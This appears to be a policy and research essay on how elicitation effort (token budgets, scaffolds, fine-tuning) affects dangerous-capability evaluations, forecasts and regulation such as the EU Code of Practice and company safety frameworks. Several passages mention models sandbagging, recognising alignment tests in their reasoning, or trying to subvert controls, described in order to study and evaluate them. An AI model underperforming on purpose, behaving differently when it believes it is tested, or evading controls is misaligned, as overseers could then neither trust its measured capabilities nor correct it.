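The main objection is the cost of long runs on difficult tasks. AISI is trying to find "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. Testers also can't always rerun old models. METR re-estimated so few models in January partly because some were no longer publicly available, and those models may never have a score beyond the old small-budget one.

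AISI could therefore continue its 2.5-million-token trend and publish a second trend for newer models at a much larger budget. The second trend would cover fewer years but be a better basis for predicting what people can soon do with these models.

### Why horizons may overstate real-world ability

The errors from small budgets all make models look weaker than they are, but other features of these tests make models look stronger. For example, METR times people who are new to the project, as a new employee or freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project might finish an "8-hour" task much sooner, so a model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily replace that person for a day.

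METR's standard tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a program scores the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

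Developers may also be training for this kind of test unintentionally. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the most important range of lengths for the models of the time, most of them involving hacking or machine learning. Companies train their models heavily in both areas because customers want those skills. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon without a similar improvement in other work.

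Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant and horizons doubled every 4.2 months, forecasts based on the estimates would be 21 to 23 months too early for real work at these companies. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the error larger for later dates.

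Naam estimated the METR horizons in these ratios from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements. Some of the difference may come from that conversion. The companies' employees may have used smaller budgets or weaker scaffolds than a tester would, in which case the internal figures also contain an elicitation gap.

Naam's and AISI's corrections point in opposite directions, and how much weight each deserves depends on what is being forecast. Someone predicting when AI could take over a company's research should give more weight to the internal figures, because that work is messy and often hard to check. The large-budget horizon deserves more weight in forecasts of attacks on poorly defended networks, since an attacker can usually tell whether a step has worked and can keep trying after many failures.

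## Three attempts to build elicitation into capability forecasts

AISI didn't learn how much its token cap had distorted its forecast until it retested models with a larger budget. It would be better to account for elicitation in advance, and three groups tried to do this between 2023 and 2025. One expressed the gain from better elicitation as an equivalent increase in training compute. Another fine-tuned small models and used the results to predict what larger ones would do. Apollo Research made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation.

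### Converting elicitation into training compute

Five extra points on a maths test may represent much more progress than five extra points on a trivia quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They applied it to tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The calculation has four steps:

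1. Train a model with an amount of compute $C$ and measure its score $p$.
2. Train a model with the same compute, add the enhancement and measure the new score $p^*$.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model would need to score $p^*$ without the enhancement.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

One entry concerns Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, yet on tests of facts, maths and dates it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³. The ratio of these two figures gives a gain of more than 20. This is a minimum, because it would be the gain if Toolformer had only matched GPT-3. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute. On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, so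 the gain was about 1.

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, but some were expensive to run. In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the best. This let a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, at about 200 times the usual running cost. That is too expensive for most products, but an attacker with a single target may be able to afford it.

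Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers rather than running their own experiments. Many of those papers were written by the techniques' inventors, who had reason to choose tests on which their technique did well. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so some of the difference between their scores may not be due to tools.

The estimates also depend on how much larger models improve on the test. If extra training compute barely raises the score, any technique that does raise it will seem equivalent to a huge increase in compute. This probably inflated the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Davidson and colleagues first put its gain at 9 or more on several tests, using Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM had trained on too little data for its size, so it was a weak comparison. With results from newer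 models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the figure meaningless. Part of the drop may be because the newer tests involved less mathematics.

The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model can't attempt without a scaffold. For example, extra training compute can't give a model access to a command line. This is a serious limitation because release decisions now often depend on what models can do as agents.

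### The safety buffer, and whether gains multiply

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers use a "safety buffer", their name for the safety margin. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. They think a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can block risky enhancements.

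In principle, the compute-equivalent gain could supply $G$, the part of the margin that covers further elicitation. If a test score rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in training compute, then

$$G = s \log_{10}(\text{CEG})$$

Suppose $s$ is 12. An enhancement worth 5 times the compute adds 8.4 points, and one worth 20 times adds 15.6. If the gains multiply, applying both adds 24 points. If the weaker one contributes nothing once the stronger is in place, applying both adds only 15.6. A developer whose model is 20 points below the threshold would need to know which is right, because the model would cross the threshold only if the gains multiply.

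Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, which makes sense if the techniques correct the same mistakes. They estimated that fine-tuning PaLM on science and maths to produce Minerva improved its results on school maths problems as much as using about 5 times the compute would have. Adding a majority vote among many answers raised that estimate only to 6 times.

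But *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024) reports a case where the gains multiplied. On a set of multi-step research questions, one agent scaffold improved performance as much as using about 400 times the compute would, and another as much as about 4 times. Together they were equivalent to about 1,800 times the compute. This is a single test, and the figure of 400 comes from a line through two data points.

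Lifland and colleagues wanted a trend over time, so they had to choose a rule for combining gains. They grouped the techniques into five categories, sorted the categories from the largest gain $C_0$ to the smallest $C_4$, and discounted each more than the one before:

$$\text{CEG}_{\text{total}} = C_0 \cdot C_1^{0.6} \cdot C_2^{0.36} \cdot C_3^{0.216} \cdot C_4^{0.130}$$

Each exponent is 0.6 times the previous one, and they call the 0.6 arbitrary. Their category totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these gives about 860 million, but applying the exponents first reduces the product to about 45,000. The result therefore depends heavily on a guess, and even the lower figure is hard to believe as a general measure of what elicitation adds.

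The line through Lifland and colleagues' estimates rises about tenfold a year. At that rate, six months of better elicitation would be worth about 3.2 times the training compute. That is close to the fourfold increase in effective compute that required a new assessment under Anthropic's former policy. They stress that the data are too poor for a good forecast and that someone needs to run experiments.

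A later estimate is compatible with theirs. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. An earlier estimate that focused on pre-training was a factor of about 3 per year. Multiplying this by the tenfold gain from enhancements gives 30, which is within MIRI's range. The match could be a coincidence, because both estimates are rough and cover different years.

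### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Measuring a compute-equivalent gain requires a score that rises with training compute. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then begin to improve, a pattern researchers call emergence. Before that point, anyone trying to predict a dangerous skill has no trend to extend.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information earlier. When they fine-tuned models on a task, improvement began in weaker models than it did with prompting alone. With more fine-tuning examples, it began in weaker models still. They measured how the starting point moved as they changed the number of examples, then extrapolated down to the handful that a user might put in a prompt. (Their prediction is therefore for few-shot prompting, which includes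 a few worked examples, and not for zero-shot.)

They described the score as flat up to a point and then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

$L$ is the model's pre-training loss, which falls as models get stronger. $B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is how steeply the score rises, and $E$ is the loss at which it starts to rise. They then fitted a law for how $E$ depends on $D$, the number of examples:

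$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants estimated from the fine-tuning results. Suppose they are 0.05, 1 and 1.7, with natural logarithms. With 8,000 examples, improvement starts at a loss of 2.15. With 400 examples it starts at 2.00, and with five examples in the prompt it starts at 1.78. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.05 would see no sign of the skill by prompting. By fine-tuning that model and weaker ones on different amounts of data, the developer could estimate that the skill will appear at a loss of 1.78, and work out how much more training compute that requires.

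Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open-weight models. They fitted the law to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, which scored at or near chance when prompted. They then checked the law against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its predictions of the starting point were within 0.1 units of loss on all four tasks.

They also removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method could have worked. On academic multiple-choice questions, it predicted emergence with 4.3 times less training compute than the first successful model needed. The factor was 3.9 for school maths problems, but only 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense questions. Predictions from weaker models failed. On school maths, one prediction also failed between two that succeeded, so a developer can't assume that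 a correct prediction will stay correct as it adds data.

Predicting a capability from models trained with a quarter of the compute gives a developer roughly one assessment's notice under a rule like Anthropic's. By comparison, OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those predictions were for tasks where scores were already rising.

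For a harder task, Snell and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The team predicted that the skill would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction without a larger model trained on the same data.

One objection to this approach is that emergence comes from the choice of score, because a test that counts only exact answers makes gradual progress look sudden. A smoother measure would then give forecasters a gradual trend to extend. Snell and colleagues tried this on two of their tasks, using the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and emergence still occurred. They add that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a working attack matters more than one that is nearly right.

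The method has more trouble with agents, because fine-tuning on one task may not help much when the model has to combine many skills, as in a long attack on a network. The law may also not transfer to a model with a different design or kind of training.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals a latent skill or speeds up learning. Either way, anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can fine-tune it too, so the predicted date is only when people will be able to get the same skill by prompting.

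### Two forecasts for the same date

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) accounts for elicitation by making two forecasts, one for general-purpose agents with little elicitation and one for the best agents available. The forecasts cover SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported problems in real software), Cybench (hacking), and RE-Bench (machine-learning research).

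Apollo first extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. It then used the relationship between Elo ratings and test scores to predict future models' scores. For the beginning of 2026, it predicted 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% for the best agents.

The high forecast was somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 80.8% over 25 runs, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. Zero Shot Press' *The Benchmark Revolution* gives 79.2% as the top score that month. Other forecasters expected faster progress than Apollo did. The estimate on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), a forecasting question with 15 participants, was 7 January 2026.

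The low forecast was much too low. Its conditions most closely match those of a leaderboard on which the test's developers run every model in the same simple agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, values these results because the companies selling the models did not produce them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites a score of 59.9% on this leaderboard for GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. Larger models did far better. In the survey of published scores that showed scaffolds mattering less over time, the lowest figure for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was 73.2%, 19 points above the forecast.

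Apollo had predicted a 33-point difference between weak and strong elicitation, but in that survey the best and worst scaffolds for the two Claude models differed by about 4 points. This is probably because developers had trained models to use tools and reason at length, so a simple agent now included much of what had required a special scaffold. Apollo had warned that its method left out recent gains from using more computing time, and some of the researchers thought their estimates were too conservative, which proved true of the low forecast but not the high one.

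The test itself makes the high forecast difficult to judge. Epoch AI labels SWE-Bench Verified "flawed" and has estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors. A model that solved every sound task might therefore score only 90% to 95%, so a forecast of 87% left little room for further progress. Developers have also begun to move to a harder test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.)

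The scores used to check a forecast also depend on elicitation. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-Bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Someone checking Apollo's forecast against Epoch AI's results would have reached different conclusions before and after the upgrade, even though the models were the same.

The other two forecasts are harder to score. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported results on hacking exercises under conditions that don't fit neatly into either of Apollo's categories. Results on RE-Bench depend on how many hours the agent gets, and a separate Metaculus question about that test allows anything from 8 to 32 hours.

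AISI's 2026 estimates at two token budgets improve on this idea. What counted as "low elicitation" became much stronger as developers improved their models, but a token limit stays the same for every model. AISI can therefore measure how the gap changes, whereas Apollo had to assume it.

### What happens when forecasters rely on published studies

Apollo at least knew roughly what kind of agent had produced each score, but forecasters who work from the academic literature often don't. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to search 112,303 records of papers from 2022 to 2026, and found 18,574 that tested language models on practical work such as medicine, law and coding. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran the test.

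The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. Of the 3,868 papers from 2026, 185 still used GPT-3.5 or an older model as their strongest.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed they were run 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index.

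Like AISI's token cap, the lag makes forecast dates too late, and because it is widening, it also makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year, which is about one major generation by Gringras and Salahshoor's measure. If the lag grows by 4 points a year, the models in published studies gain only 8. A forecaster who mistakes those models for the best available will expect a level 24 points above today's best to arrive in a little over four years instead of two.

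This calculation covers only the choice of model, and weak settings can add to the error. Among full-text papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% said whether the model had access to them. 1.2% disclosed every relevant setting. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A forecaster who reads that AI fails at some task usually can't tell whether better elicitation would have changed the result.

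Gringras and Salahshoor estimate how weak settings might add up. They start from Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using a simpler scaffold, which bring the calculated score down to 9.9%. They present this as an illustration, and it isn't a sound basis for correcting a forecast. Only three of the nine downgrades come from direct measurements on that test, and each of those also switches to an older model. The calculation also multiplies the losses together as though they were independent, the same doubtful assumption behind multiplying compute-equivalent gains.

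The audit doesn't show that the studies reached the wrong conclusions, because nobody reran them with current models. It also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The median gap varied by subject, from 12.63 points in education to 3.09 in scientific reasoning, so a forecast about AI tutors based on published studies needs a larger correction than one about AI scientists.

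### Early warning and new techniques

Of the three methods, fine-tuning can give the earliest warning of a particular skill, because it works while every prompted model still scores at chance. Apollo's method works only after scores have begun to rise. A compute-equivalent gain doesn't provide a date by itself, but it helps a developer set a margin for an existing model, which is often more urgent than knowing when the next one will be dangerous.

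Of the three attempts, only Apollo's includes predictions that were published before the outcome and can now be compared with it. Snell and colleagues' successes are weaker evidence of foresight because the larger models already existed. They also compared several versions of their law on the same four tasks, and the version they used generally predicted best, so it might do worse on other tasks.

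All three methods have trouble when a new technique appears. Apollo's forecast shows how reasoning models can cause this trouble by changing how well a simple agent performs. Snell and colleagues' law could fail similarly because it ties a skill to pre-training loss. If a new kind of post-training brings out the skill in an existing model, the skill appears earlier than the law predicts, even though the loss hasn't changed.

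Davidson and colleagues could list only the techniques that existed in 2023. Lifland and colleagues' trend includes future techniques, on the assumption that people will keep finding them at the past rate. A developer setting a margin for an open-weight model needs some allowance for future techniques, but the only available figure comes from a formula with an arbitrary constant.

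## What current law and company policies require of developers

Nobody has a well-tested way to predict what later elicitation will add to a model, but developers still have to decide how hard to test and how much margin to keep. European Union law now limits those decisions, while companies in the United States mostly write their own rules.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed public rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a legal category that roughly corresponds to the most capable ones. EU law presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

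Companies that sign the chapter must use elicitation that is at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. Such methods include adjusting the computing time, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

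The elicitation must also match how the company expects people to use the model and what likely misusers could achieve. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that normally runs in its own scaffold with 5 million tokens per task. The company has to test the model in that scaffold. If a criminal group could jailbreak the model and use 50 million tokens on each attack, the company also has to test a version without refusals with that many tokens.

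Evaluators need enough time, computing power and engineering support, partly to spot bugs and refusals that lower a score. They also need adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning and a version with few safeguards. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must keep a safety margin for under-elicitation and for capability gained after the test. This margin is the $G$ in the decision rule, but the Code gives no figure for it.

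Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says companies are exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator or if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which is a weakness because a model that scores no higher than a safe one may only need a different scaffold to score higher, as GPT-5.4 did in CORE-Agent.

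### What the EU can enforce

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary. Whether or not they sign the Code, the EU's AI Act requires all providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign have to show it some other way.

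*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for these duties and 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In August 2025, the first list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The large Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models, were not on the list.

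The compute threshold can also miss important models. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s to train gpt-oss-120b. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, so even at full speed throughout, training took at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The presumption would therefore not have covered gpt-oss-120b, though the Commission can add individual models to the category.

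### What the companies' own policies require

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy is version 3.4, from July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. In the table, an asterisk marks entries from that framework's February 2025 version.

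| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model version to test | No rule | Almost no refusals, highest settings, "best presently-available scaffolds" | Model with a scaffold and other enhancements* |
| Fine-tuning | No rule | Expected if the company will release the weights | Not named* |
| Margin | No rule | Allowance for uncertainty, no figure | Alert level meant to give warning before the next round of tests* |
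| Retesting after release | New Risk Report every 3–6 months | After significant changes in deployment, otherwise "as needed" | Detection "throughout the model lifecycle" |
| Who checks | Chief executive and a designated officer; outside review in some cases | Internal advisory group and leadership; outside testers if OpenAI thinks them warranted | Mainly Google itself; outsiders "where required or appropriate" |

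OpenAI has the most specific rules about what to test. Its testers are supposed to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could elicit from the AI. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI suggests finding elicitation that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the true score.

OpenAI has also acted before it had a firm result. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level, in hacking. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. This resembles Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4, except that OpenAI settled the question within a month.

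Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from numerical requirements to judgement. Its 2023 policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold compute buffer. On a test where ten times the training compute adds 12 points, that buffer corresponds to 9.3 points. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a duty to match the elicitation efforts of likely attackers and informally estimate later gains. It thought specific methods could become outdated and the science was too immature to set a precise buffer. The 2026 policy omits both the figures and the duty.

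Anthropic now promises to publish its evidence and its assessment of the remaining risk, and says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. These commitments let testers adopt better methods without waiting for a new policy. But if Anthropic tested a model weakly, an outsider could criticise the result but not point to a broken rule. The policy requires an outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. An outside party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

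An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". All three companies therefore rely mainly on their own staff to judge whether their elicitation was good enough.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Before they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no standard for elicitation, such as requiring fine-tuning, a minimum token budget or tests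 on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

SB 53 can still affect elicitation because it makes a company's own framework enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises to retest its models whenever a much better scaffold appears, California can penalize it for failing to do so, but the state has little to enforce if the company promises only to reassess "as needed."

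A company's enforceable promises may not be in its best-known policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document about complying with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices that go beyond the law, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document.

New York came closer to regulating elicitation. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they tested whether people could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

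The federal commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Auditors could examine elicitation, but a pledge to work with them doesn't ensure that they will.

### What outside evaluators need

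An evaluator who can use only the public product can test how well its safeguards work, but needs a version that doesn't refuse requests to find out what the model could do without those safeguards, as OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss showed. Permission to fine-tune also matters, because fine-tuning is the most reliable known way to restore a skill that a model has but doesn't show in testing.

Evaluators also need to see the model's reasoning, because its answers alone may not show whether it recognised a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it did not seem to be sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger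 signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs.

A large token budget helps less if the scaffold uses it poorly. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffold condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of a long attack. Outside testers may not know that a model depends on this. OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and recommends that reports disclose the model's settings, tools, budget and number of attempts.

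Some evaluators already get part of the access they need. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version of the model and its raw reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning.

### The embedded-evaluator agreements

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written earlier, under much weaker terms. It relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though the company redacted nothing. Reviewers with only the report can find a flaw in the argument, but they can't check whether a better scaffold would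 change the scores. That check matters because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

Wider access helps evaluators more than it helps the public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed, but readers still have to trust its judgement of that evidence, much of which METR thought had several plausible interpretations.

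OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

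These projects focus on how models tend to behave, and none tests how much a model could help someone build a weapon. METR can run its own elicitation experiments on versions of the model saved during training, but it will be trying to bring out misbehaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of resources, which includes saved versions of models, source code and training data. The list doesn't mention permission to fine-tune, though it may not be complete.

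Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but finds it plausible that it meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, as the company claims. Mowshowitz also welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

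The agreements do improve the timing of outside tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who arrives a week before release also has little time to improve a scaffold, as METR found with o1-preview.

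### Objections to stricter rules

The people who drafted the EU's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. This partly answers the objection that small developers can't afford state-of-the-art elicitation, but the drafters also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover too many models as training gets cheaper.

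The cost depends on the kind of test. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running all 71 of its short exercises ten times would cost roughly $7,000. Most companies that can train such a model can afford that. Trials with dozens of biologists are much more expensive and harder to organise. A sensible rule could require automated tests of every covered model and reserve expert trials for models whose scores are too high to rule out danger.

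Security is a stronger objection. Attackers would want to steal a model without refusals, and each additional person with access could leak it. Competitors could also train their own models on its raw reasoning. OpenAI's agreements address these risks with a secure on-site environment and conflict-of-interest rules. These precautions reduce the risk but make it harder for a second team to check the first team's work.

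It is also hard to audit whether elicitation was "state of the art". A tester who used 10 million tokens per task in early 2025 may have been following good practice, but by 2026 a test with the same budget could miss an attack that the model would complete with more tokens. An auditor has to judge the effort by what testers knew at the time, and the company's own researchers often know more about this than the auditor.

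With a checklist and the test records, auditors can at least catch basic omissions like those Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its list of shortfalls under its first policy. Some evaluations did not let the model reason step by step or choose the best of several answers, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy required. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

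A checklist doesn't show whether testers used a technique well. To check this, an auditor could have a second team try to beat the score, as METR's guidelines suggest, or ask the testers to recover a harmless skill that someone had deliberately locked. Either test would give better evidence of effort than a signed statement, and neither requires a fixed definition of "state of the art".

### A better scaffold appears six months after release

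Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold of 60 on a 100-point hacking test. Its model scores 45 with the best available scaffold. The developer adds 8 points for further elicitation and 4 for error, gets 57 and releases the model. Six months later, researchers publish a scaffold that raises the score to 58. Adding the 4 points for error brings the total to 62, which is above the threshold even with no allowance for further elicitation.

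The EU Code is the clearest about what a developer must do when someone else builds a better scaffold for its model. A signatory must update its report to the Commission's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. More capable tools and better evaluation methods can both count as such developments. The developer would therefore have to reassess the model, and it could not keep relying on the old scaffold, because its tests must match what likely misusers can do. If the model is among its most capable, an updated report is normally due every six months anyway.

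Under Anthropic's current policy, the next Risk Report would be due at about this time and would cover the model, but no rule requires testing the model in the new scaffold. The policy that applied to Claude Opus 4 was stricter on this point, because it required a full reassessment once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

If OpenAI added the scaffold to a product as a significant new feature, the change could count as a new deployment and require new tests. If outsiders published it, OpenAI would decide whether to retest, because it has promised to follow developments in elicitation and reassess its evaluations as needed. Google DeepMind aims to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, so a retest would fit its policy, but Google would mostly judge for itself whether one was necessary.

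California's law would probably require nothing new unless the company's own framework promises a retest, because the developer has not modified the model. New York's law is similar. Under the White House accord, an outside auditor might notice the new scaffold and ask about it.

If a retest confirms the score of 58, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its classifiers, restrict access or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do little except warn the maintainers of software the model could attack.
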